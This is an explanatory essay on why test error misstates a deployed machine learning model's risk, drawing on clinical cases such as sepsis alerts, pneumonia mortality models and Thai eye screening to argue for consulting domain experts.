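# Estimating the risk of a deployed machine learning model with the help of domain experts

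## Test error and the risk of a model in use

A machine learning model is a program that turns data about a case into a prediction, using settings that a computer has fitted to past examples. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and banks use them to sort loan applications. Before anyone relies on a model, developers test it on recorded examples and count its errors. This count omits much of what determines the model's harm in use, such as which patients or applicants a particular hospital or bank sees, which errors matter there, and what the staff do with the output. Domain experts (people who know the field and the place where the model will run, whether or not they know machine learning) can estimate that harm before the model is deployed, and a hospital can use their estimates to choose between models.

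### Loss, training and testing

Training uses a loss, a number that scores one prediction against the recorded answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities such as blood pressure, developers often use the squared difference between the prediction and the answer. The training algorithm searches for settings that minimize the average loss over the training examples. That average is the usual learning objective, the quantity computed from data that training minimizes or maximizes.

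Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out the textbook theory behind this. They assume that every example comes independently from one unknown distribution D, that is, from a fixed set of possible cases, each with its own probability. For a classifier h, which maps an input x to a label, and a sample S of m examples with correct labels y, they define:

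- risk: R_D(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new case from D
- empirical risk: R̂_S(h) = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / m

Empirical risk minimisation means picking the classifier with the lowest empirical risk. If h is fixed before anyone sees S, its empirical risk equals its risk on average. This does not hold for the training examples, because the algorithm picked h for doing well on them. Developers therefore hold some examples back, train on the rest, and measure the error rate on the held-out examples, which is called the test error. The test error is precise with enough held-out examples. For instance, a test error of 6% on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

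Learning theorists call R_D(h) the true risk, or true error, of the model because it is defined over the whole distribution D rather than a sample. However, it describes only D, the source of the recorded data, and a hospital across the country is a different source.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training and test data and the cases it is used on. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a new hospital may have older patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have sepsis there as in the training data. The link between inputs and answers can also change, for instance when a new treatment alters what a symptom predicts.

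Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add a cause unrelated to the population: faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Such a fault could occur when a laboratory starts reporting glucose in another unit. They also point out that outcomes often arrive late or never, so operators monitor the inputs instead, but a change in the inputs does not show how it affects the model.

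A model's accuracy can drop sharply on data from a new source. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline polyps, which are growths in the bowel, on colonoscopy images. They counted an outline as right if its overlap with the correct one was more than half of the total area the two covered. The network got 87% of held-out images right when they came from the same source as its training data, but 74%, 71% and 33% on images from three other sources.

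Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model inside their record software. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, the first version missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at a large academic centre and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

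Despite those figures, many of the alerts were false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% of the flagged encounters in Michigan were sepsis, or nearly seven false alarms for every true one, and 26% in Oregon, or about three. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC of the four sites, but only 20% of its flagged encounters were sepsis. Sepsis was rarer there (1.8% of the encounters analysed, against 6.4% in Oregon), so even a low false alarm rate produced many false alarms for each real case.

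### Deployment risk

The deployment risk of a model is the expected cost of using it in its deployment environment, meaning the place, people, equipment and cases around it. Sort the cases into kinds s, and the model's mistakes into kinds e. Then, for a model h:

R_dep(h) = Σ_s p(s) · Σ_e q(e | s, h) · c(e, s)

Here p(s) is the share of cases of kind s, q(e | s, h) is how often h makes mistake e on such cases, and c(e, s) is the loss from that mistake on such a case. The formula reduces to test error if p comes from the recorded data and every mistake has a loss of 1. Before deployment, all three quantities are partly unknown, because nobody has counted the cases that will arrive or scored the model on the unfamiliar ones, and the dataset does not record the loss from a missed diagnosis.

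Someone deciding whether to deploy a model may also use "true risk" to mean the expected harm from using it. Unlike the learning theorist's R_D(h), this quantity covers the cases in use and measures harm instead of mistakes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) defines a target risk that falls between the two. It is the expected loss in the population where the model will run, but the evaluator chooses the loss function, which may not measure harm.

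In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) argued that the standard theory deals inadequately with the choice of loss function. A loss function compares a prediction with an answer and returns an abstract number. In an application, that number may represent harm to people, and the same mistake may be harmful for some people and trivial for others. This is why c in the formula depends on the kind of case as well as the kind of mistake.

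Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assign dollar costs to the polyp network's outcomes. A correct detection costs $635, the price of the endoscopy. A failed detection costs $6,735, and having a clinician step in costs about $1,925. At the accuracies above, the expected cost per patient is roughly $1,430 on the home data and $4,720 on the worst of the other sources. They then simulated streams of images with a growing share from other sources. Once that share passed about 40%, using the network on its own cost more than calling in a clinician every time, even though its accuracy on the home images had not changed. They offer the prices as an illustration, based largely on US figures, so the 40% threshold can't be assumed to hold at another clinic.

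Error rates also depend on how staff use the output. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. They first used the highest score from each hospitalisation, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead evaluated each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. Many hospitals mute an alert for a while after it fires, to spare staff repeated alerts. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

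This is a preprint from one regional system, which ran the model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop at their four sites, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a twelve-hour window. Even so, muting is a ward policy, and an evaluator who doesn't know about it will not simulate it.

### Models A and B

A hypothetical hospital must choose between two models for flagging urgent cases. The test data come from its existing wards, but it will also use the chosen model on a new ward with a different kind of patient. A missed urgent case has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so the cost ratio (how many times worse one error is than the other) is 20.

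| Per 1,000 patients | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, patients like the test data | 10 | 50 | 6% | 250 |
| Model B, patients like the test data | 15 | 65 | 8% | 365 |
| Model A, new ward | 60 | 100 | 16% | 1,300 |
| Model B, new ward | 20 | 80 | 10% | 480 |

Model A has the better test error. Now suppose a fifth of the patients come from the new ward, a share that, like the costs, the hospital would have to get from people who know it:

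- Model A: 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 1,300 = 460 units per 1,000 patients
- Model B: 0.8 × 365 + 0.2 × 480 = 388 units per 1,000 patients

The model with the better test error is the worse one to use. Notice that no single correction to the test would have brought this out. If the hospital applies the costs but sticks to the old patients, A wins by 250 to 365. If it tests on the right mix of patients but goes on counting errors, A makes 80 per 1,000 and B makes 84, and A wins again. B comes out ahead only when the hospital combines the right patients with the right costs, because A's misses pile up on the new ward and misses are the expensive errors. (Two models can part ways in use even when their test errors are equal, a condition that researchers call underspecification.)

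### How often a shift changes the ranking

There is decent evidence that real models rarely behave like A and B. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, including variants of standard image benchmarks, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Performance on the familiar data correlated strongly with performance on the shifted data. Where this holds, the best model on the test tends to remain the best in use, even if every model gets worse. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including Camelyon17, a set of medical tissue images.

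The pattern can fail outright. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data together with nuisance features (inputs that carry no real signal) can be enough to make the two accuracies correlate negatively.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested whether models that do better on validation data (held-out data for picking a model) also do better on shifted data standing in for deployment. In each run they trained 48 small networks and ranked them by loss on each kind of data. On tasks that predict the properties of molecules, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.44 and 0.77, even where the shift was deliberate. It was about zero on two protein tasks (0.01 and −0.10) and 0.19 on predicting the response to unfamiliar drugs.

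In one of the protein tasks, every variant in the deployment set was fitter than the fittest variant in the training set. Models therefore had to extrapolate, and the network that did this best was four times as wide as the one that scored best on the validation data, with a learning rate about twice as high. No amount of validation data from the training range could have shown this. Harder cases alone do not change how models rank, but cases that suit a different kind of model can.

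Models often keep their ranking by test error after a shift, so a hospital that knows nothing else should probably go by it. But the studies compare models by accuracy or loss, not by cost. Model A is more accurate than the other model across the full mix of patients but still has the higher cost, so even a perfect correlation between test accuracy and accuracy in use would not justify choosing it.

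### Known and unknown probabilities

The totals of 460 and 388 are based on the assumption that every probability is known. Varshney uses the word "risk" only for that situation, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, so the expected cost can be calculated. Under what Varshney calls epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities themselves are wholly or partly unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. Safety then means reducing both the expected harm and the possibility of unexpected harm.

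Training a model to minimize average loss accounts for risk but not for ignorance about the cases it will be used on. The recorded cases may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, perhaps one that nobody can identify. Some kinds of case may be so rare that the sample contains none, and the model's output for them then depends on the algorithm's assumptions instead of on evidence.

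Varshney adds that a deployed model handles a finite number of cases, and when that number is small, the harm it actually does (the "operational risk") can far exceed the expected harm. Model A misses 60 in 1,000 patients on the new ward, so the expected number of misses among the first 50 patients is three. If the misses are independent, the chance of six or more is about one in thirteen.

Ulichney and Coston use data to fill some of the gap. They take each recorded case with a known outcome and multiply its loss by the frequency of such cases in the new population relative to the original one. They then divide by the probability that the outcome was recorded, since hospitals often learn the outcome only for patients a doctor chose to test. On intensive-care records, this tracked the target risk better than correcting for only the change in population or only the missing outcomes.

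The method needs patient records from the new place, but not outcomes. It assumes that the recorded features account for who got tested and that the link between features and outcomes is the same in both places. Neither assumption can be checked from the data. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of a recorded outcome, and the old population must include the kinds of patients found in the new one. The method cannot be used for a ward that has not opened, because the ward has no records. Reweighting also fails if the old data contain no patients like those the ward will treat.

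The remaining option is to ask someone, such as a head nurse, what share of patients will come from the new ward. A hospital that does this is in practice siding with some decision theorists, who hold that a probability can express any uncertainty. Varshney mentions this view but does not adopt it. If the nurse answers "a fifth", the formula gives the same result whether the nurse counted referrals or guessed. If the share turns out to be 5%, the costs are about 303 for Model A and 371 for Model B, and the hospital should have kept A.

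## Why deployment risk is hard to write into a learning objective

The hospital in the example had to ask a nurse about the new ward before it could choose between two finished models. It might hope to skip that step by writing the deployment risk into the learning objective, so that training would return the model with the lowest expected cost. Five things make this hard:

- Some costs have no agreed number.
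- The data lack some of the cases that the model will meet.
- The recorded outcomes date from before anyone acted on the model, and acting on it changes them.
- Nobody can list every way in which the model could fail.
- Even a correct objective can leave many models tied for first place.

Some of these are stronger than others, and better training methods partly answer them.

### Costs without a number

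Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want to understand a model, rather than just check its accuracy, because its formal objective (performance on a test set) doesn't match the consequences of using it in the real world. The usual metrics are computed only from the model's predictions and the right answers. If a hospital has seen a good score and still wants an explanation, it probably cares about something the score doesn't measure.

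Lipton's example is an algorithm for hiring, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once. An employer can put a number on productivity, such as sales per employee, and train on it. Ethics and legality typically "cannot be directly optimized". To include them, the employer would need an objective along these lines:

productivity − λ · (number of unfair or unlawful decisions)

The employer would have to count the unlawful decisions in its past records, but personnel files rarely show which rejections were unlawful. It would also have to choose λ, the amount of productivity worth giving up to avoid one such decision. Employers can't legally discriminate in exchange for higher productivity, so no value of λ accurately represents the law.

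Some values are easier to formalise than this example suggests. Doshi-Velez and Kim note in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that researchers have formally defined fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both followed. An employer could require a model to shortlist equally qualified men and women at the same rate, and an algorithm could enforce that. But someone has to choose the definition and decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a lender can protect specific groups and still miss a bias that nobody considered.

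Medical models can also leave out harm to patients because a convenient cost figure is available. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and a second model that uses those predictions to decide who should get extra help after discharge, such as phone calls and home visits. The second model needs the cost of a readmission. A hospital may set this cost itself and may include a penalty for the poor care behind an avoidable readmission. The researchers instead used the average cost of past readmissions, which in effect sets the penalty to zero. That's a reasonable default, but because it came from accounting records, nobody had to judge how bad an avoidable readmission is for the patient.

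### Cases missing from the data

A learning objective gives no weight to kinds of cases that nobody recorded, and sometimes those are the cases the model is for. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, in order to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their data covered 14,199 inpatients from 78 US hospitals, so it included no one whom doctors had treated at home from the start. Cooper and colleagues recognised that a good test result wasn't enough, and called for careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

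Other gaps are harder to spot. The pneumonia database stored a heart rate of 0 both when the rate was normal and when the medical record didn't give one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that 91% of the same patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, and that none had a recorded value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. A hospital that entered everyone's actual heart rate would therefore give the model unfamiliar inputs for most of its patients. The test error would not reflect this problem, because the test patients came from the same database.

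The data may also contain clues that will be missing when the model is deployed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. A model that helps make the diagnosis has to work before anyone has drawn those marks.

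This sort of dependence doesn't always cause harm. The model in *Using Highly Detailed Administrative Data to Predict Pneumonia Mortality* gets much of its predictive power from what physicians ordered for each patient. Its developers warned that accuracy might vary between hospitals with different prescribing habits, but the model did well across several subgroups of hospitals. Whether a missing or misleading kind of case matters depends on the deployment environment, and an objective built from the old data contains no information about that environment.

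More data can often fill the gap. For example, a hospital can record real heart rates for a year and retrain the model. Collecting the missing data on the pneumonia patients would be much harder to justify, because doctors would have to send home people they believed to be in danger and record how many died.

### Outcomes that change when people use the model

Cooper and colleagues' study was part of a larger mid-1990s project that evaluated machine learning on important healthcare problems. The plan for pneumonia was to estimate each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

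The models did well by the usual measures. With every method Cooper and colleagues used, fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the 30% predicted most likely to survive. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's AUROC was only about 0.02 higher.

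One of the other methods produced readable if-then rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one rule said a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The modellers found this odd, and Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question it. They raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting.

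The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they told the modellers that the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma had probably been admitted straight to hospital, perhaps to intensive care. They probably also came in sooner, because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing. Quick and aggressive treatment had pushed their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general.

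The modellers noticed the rule, and the doctors explained it. Without that explanation, the team might have dismissed the rule as noise or accepted it as a discovery. Accounts differ on how certain the explanation is. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact in 2015, the doctors in Caruana's 2017 account say "probably", and the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses "presumably". The argument doesn't depend much on the details, because if anything about the patients' usual care was keeping them alive, a model that led doctors to withdraw that care would put them in danger.

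The problem shows up clearly when the treatment a is written into the probability that the model estimates. For a patient with features x:

P(death | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(death | x, a)

Training rewards a model for matching the left-hand side, which averages over the treatments that past doctors chose. The hospital needs one term on the right, the probability of death if the patient goes home. Suppose 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home (both figures are invented), and every asthmatic in the data went to intensive care. A perfect learner will estimate their risk at 5%, well below the 11% death rate among all patients in the data. The hospital would then send them home because their estimated risk is low, and 25% of them would die.

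The test set would not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatics in it also went to intensive care and 5% of them died, as the model predicted. Collecting more records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of 5% more precise.

Moreover, 5% is the right answer for an insurer. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care wants to know how many patients will die under the treatment they normally get. The asthma pattern makes this forecast more accurate. The same model, with the same test error, can therefore have a low deployment risk at an insurance company and a high one in an emergency department.

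The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to try on patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues explain that logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight, which the team could change from negative to positive or set to zero. They could also have repaired a neural network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics, but they had no way of finding out what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home.

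This caution meant giving up some predictive performance. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), for which Cooper was the corresponding author, argues that even small gains in prediction are likely to improve care significantly when a disease is so common and costly. On the dataset where the network led by 0.86 to 0.77, the team may have given up a large improvement in care. They couldn't weigh that loss against the harm from the network's other patterns because they didn't know what those patterns were.

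Caruana and colleagues found some likely candidates in 2015, when they fitted the old data with a model that adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so that a person can inspect each part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUROC 0.857 against 0.843). It contained the asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it. The 1990s project had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns.

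People can also change the score a model gives them. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which depend partly on the ratio of credit used to credit available. A borrower can improve this ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, without spending less. Once borrowers know that lenders look at the ratio, it becomes a worse guide to who will repay.

### Failures nobody has listed

Chest pain was missing from the project's list of hazards for about twenty years. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this situation incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. The omission causes a bias of unknown size that doesn't show up in any calculation. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, and their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position that combines several measurements. The estimate may be well off, but engineers can calculate how far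 off it is likely to be and plan accordingly.

If the hospital is unsure of the new ward's share of patients, it can use the formula for deployment risk to compare the models at several shares. But if nobody mentions the new ward, the formula has no term for it, and the hospital chooses Model A with no reason to think anything is wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that, for complex tasks, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail, and checking every possible input is infeasible. They also describe a clinical system whose objective includes controlling cholesterol but not whether patients will keep to the treatment. Even if everything in that objective is correct, the system could recommend a drug that patients stop taking.

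Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt from this argument systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences and those that people have studied and used long enough to trust, such as postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A hospital model in its tenth year on the same wards might be exempt, but a newly deployed one would not.

Making a model readable helps less as the model grows, because someone still has to know which terms to check. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission from nearly 4,000 features, with 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk.

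Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction also complicates consulting experts, because one of their examples of an unquantified bias is the effect of using domain knowledge to choose a model. A nurse can add the new ward to the hospital's list, but the hospital has no standard error for the nurse's own mistakes.

### One objective, many models

Even if the hospital weighted each kind of error correctly, used the right cases and left nothing out of the objective, training might still return the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave differently elsewhere, and the objective provides no reason to prefer one to another.

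They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and this rate is all we can estimate from early case counts. A growth rate of 0.2 could mean β = 0.3 with D = 10, or β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be sick at once at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. Epidemiologists distinguish such cases using knowledge from other sources, such as how long patients carry the virus.

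The asthma problem differs from the epidemic example because the pattern was really in the data, so any model that fitted the data well would tend to learn it. In the epidemic example, both pairs of values fit the data equally well, so the forecast depends on which pair the computer happens to start near.

For large neural networks, nobody can write out the tied models as equations, so D'Amour and colleagues look for them by experiment. They run a complete training procedure many times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They check that the resulting models perform nearly equally well on an ordinary test. Then they run stress tests, which use cases chosen to resemble a particular difficulty in use, and compare how much the models' performance varies on these tests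 and on the ordinary one. They also check whether performance on the ordinary test predicts which models will do well on the stress tests.

In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same ordinary accuracy could differ by several points on the pixelated images, and ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which one would do better.

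The effect was smaller on some stress tests, such as photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the spread was only about twice that on ordinary photographs. A larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger dataset, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, a far bigger improvement than choosing the best seed for ResNet-50 could give. Its copies still varied more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test.

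In another study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They used five random seeds for each of three types of network. All 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the ordinary test.

The stress test concerned hospital routine. Most patients have a broad set of blood tests in the morning. When doctors are worried about someone, they often order a smaller set at other hours. The time of a test and the tests ordered with it therefore give information about what the staff suspect, as well as about the patient's kidneys. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the 15 versions differed more from one another. Of two versions that differed only in their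 seed, one was affected much more than the other, and most of the decisions that changed were for different patients or different times in the two versions. A hospital with a different laboratory schedule could get quite different results from models with the same test score.

D'Amour and colleagues admit that this doesn't cleanly separate routine from physiology, because kidney function also varies over the day. The department had also altered the records to protect privacy, so they are suitable only for studying methods.

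These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy on familiar data usually predicts accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy, which the test could barely distinguish. A hospital can sensibly use test error to discard the poor models and still need another criterion to choose among the good ones.

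More recent evidence suggests that the choice of model matters for individual patients even without a shift. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. The main experiments used 1,000 of these models, with 50 copies of each of four network designs for each kind of image. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. They were treated as a sample from the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose error is close to the best. The main statistical test found only two of the 1,000 models distinguishably worse than the best of their group.

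Even so, the copies disagreed on the diagnosis for 1.2% of blood cell images with one design and for 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

The 50% figure should be read with caution because it counts an image if even one of 50 copies disagrees, and the breast ultrasound test had only 156 images. The main statistical test is also lenient. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, found differences between many more of them. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the copies remained indistinguishable from the best. The models are less closely matched than the headline result suggests, though every group still had some ties at the top.

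Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several copies of a model and accepting a diagnosis only when all the copies give the same one, with a doctor handling the rest. This made the accepted diagnoses more accurate, but it can't catch errors that all the copies share, which were a noticeable problem with the X-rays. It would not have caught the asthma error either, because accurate models trained on those records would probably all have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

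### Whether a better objective solves the problem

Many methods use more refined objectives than the number of errors on recorded data. These methods help, but each needs information that the training data don't contain.

Cost-sensitive training gives a higher loss to more harmful mistakes, but someone has to supply the ratio between the costs. At the hypothetical hospital's cost ratio of 20, ignoring a patient who has probability p of being urgent has an expected cost of 20p, and raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − p. An alert is therefore worthwhile when p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. With a cost ratio of 5, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%.

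When Cooper and colleagues searched for useful combinations of features for their logistic regression, they chose by hand how much each kind of error should count. They weighted a false prediction of death twice as heavily as a false prediction of survival. If a hospital plans to send the predicted survivors home, one would expect a false prediction of survival to count for more. The weights were used only in a preparatory step, so this may not have mattered, but no one could have told from the patient records which error should count for more.

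Another method trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in a chosen set. This protects against shifts without requiring anyone to say how likely each one is, but the developer still has to choose the set. Suppose the hospital guards against up to 10% of patients coming from the new ward. Model A's worst-case cost is then 355 and Model B's is about 377, so the hospital picks A. If it guards against up to 20%, the worst-case costs are 460 and 388, and it picks B. If it guards against every possible mix of patients, it prepares for the case where all patients are of the kind the model handles worst. The calculation also requires error rates on the new ward, which someone has to measure or estimate.

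A developer can also add constraints based on clinicians' experience, for instance that asthma must never lower the predicted risk. D'Amour and colleagues favour this approach and say the constraints must be specific to the application. They argue that the field needs better ways to bring domain knowledge into training.

Developers of language models often learn the objective from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to score well by that prediction. Nobody has to write the objective down, but the result depends on who compares the outputs. Someone who had seen only the pneumonia records might well prefer the lower of two risk estimates for a patient with asthma. The comparisons also cover only the situations the developers thought to include.

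Once somebody has named a hazard, a developer can often encode it. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes nearly the same point, that if people could easily write a goal as a function, they would put it into the objective. Repairing the asthma problem in logistic regression meant changing one weight. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs and retrained it, and in this preliminary test it did just as well as before. So deployment risk is hard to write into an objective before anyone has asked the people who know the deployment environment, but it may be fairly easy afterwards.

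How easily a deployment risk can be written into a learning objective depends on the type of problem. When many models do equally well on the test data, a constraint only has to select one of them, so D'Amour and colleagues expect it to lower test accuracy little, if at all. The asthma pattern, however, improves predictions on the recorded patients. Removing it should make the test error slightly worse, so a developer whose only goal is a low test error has a reason to leave it in.

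A hazard can take some skill to remove even after someone has identified it. Caruana advises against simply deleting the asthma column, and one likely reason is that a network could partly infer who has asthma from other columns, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues suggest keeping the feature and redrawing its curve by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records got intensive treatment, the records can't show how far to raise it, so a doctor would have to estimate the amount.

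## What domain experts know that the test data do not show

The doctors on the pneumonia project could explain the asthma pattern because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma, which the records did not describe. Most of what doctors and nurses know about their workplace has no bearing on a model, but they can use the rest to answer five questions. Each answer helps fill in the formula for deployment risk, where p is the share of each kind of case, q is how often the model makes each mistake, and c is the loss from a mistake.

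| Question | Part of the formula | Who might know at the hypothetical hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases will differ from the recorded ones? | p | The head nurse of the new ward |
| Which recorded patterns are by-products of local practice? | q | Doctors who order the tests and treatments |
| Which errors do harm? | c | Doctors who treat patients after a missed diagnosis |
| What will staff do with the output? | q and c | Nurses who receive the alerts |
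| Who would catch an error? | c | Senior staff on each shift |

One person rarely has all five answers. A cardiologist may know how bad a missed heart attack is but not know that the night shift mutes the alerts.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Google developed a neural network that detects this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the network was 90% accurate in the laboratory. In Thailand, a patient could wait up to ten weeks after being photographed for a confirmed diagnosis, while the system could give a result in ten minutes.

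Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than the clinics could reliably produce. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject scans below a set standard, so that its results would be accurate. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

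A test on good photographs shows little about the effect of rejections, because there are hardly any. More than a fifth of the images were rejected, so even if the system was still right on 90% of those it accepted, fewer than 72% of all images would get a correct answer (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The quality threshold was a sensible precaution, since a guess from a dark photograph could be worse than no answer. But how much it reduced the system's usefulness depended on how many photographs would be dark, and the nurses knew about the lighting and the workload.

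The nurses' skills also affect the risk. Under the existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues report that some nurses were better than others at reading the photographs. A clinic that relied on nurses to catch the system's mistakes would therefore be safer when its more skilled nurses were working. If the clinic still had an ophthalmologist review every image, it would catch more mistakes but lose some of the time the system saved.

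Beede and colleagues describe what happened after the clinics began using the system, not a forecast by the nurses. A nurse who knew about the quality threshold could probably have warned that many photographs would fail, but estimating the share at a fifth would have been harder.

The model itself may have been fine. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial in Thailand, in which 79% of the system's positive results were correct, compared with 76% of those from retina specialists. But it also says that anyone introducing such a system has to consider workflows and local conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in a medical journal, lists slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators as difficulties without validated solutions.

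Regulators did not require developers to look for such problems. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news report on the Thai study, notes that US and European approval standards focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve patients' outcomes.

### Local practice, harm and workflow

Records of past inspections depend on what inspectors chose to inspect as well as who broke the law. In *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors*, Hoogland (2022) worked on a Dutch government model that predicts which road vehicles are breaking the rules. Hoogland spent a day with inspectors on the job and conducted interviews, then cut back the variables that mainly predicted the inspectors' own practice.

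Precision, the share of flagged vehicles with a violation, fell from 57% to 52%. The baseline, normally the precision that random picks would achieve, also fell, from 33% to 23%. The first model's precision was therefore 1.7 times its baseline, and the revised model's was 2.2 times its baseline. Someone who looked only at precision would have rejected the change. The comparison is less reliable because the different baselines suggest different test data. Hoogland also tried to reduce the errors that the model made with high confidence, but these were about as large as before.

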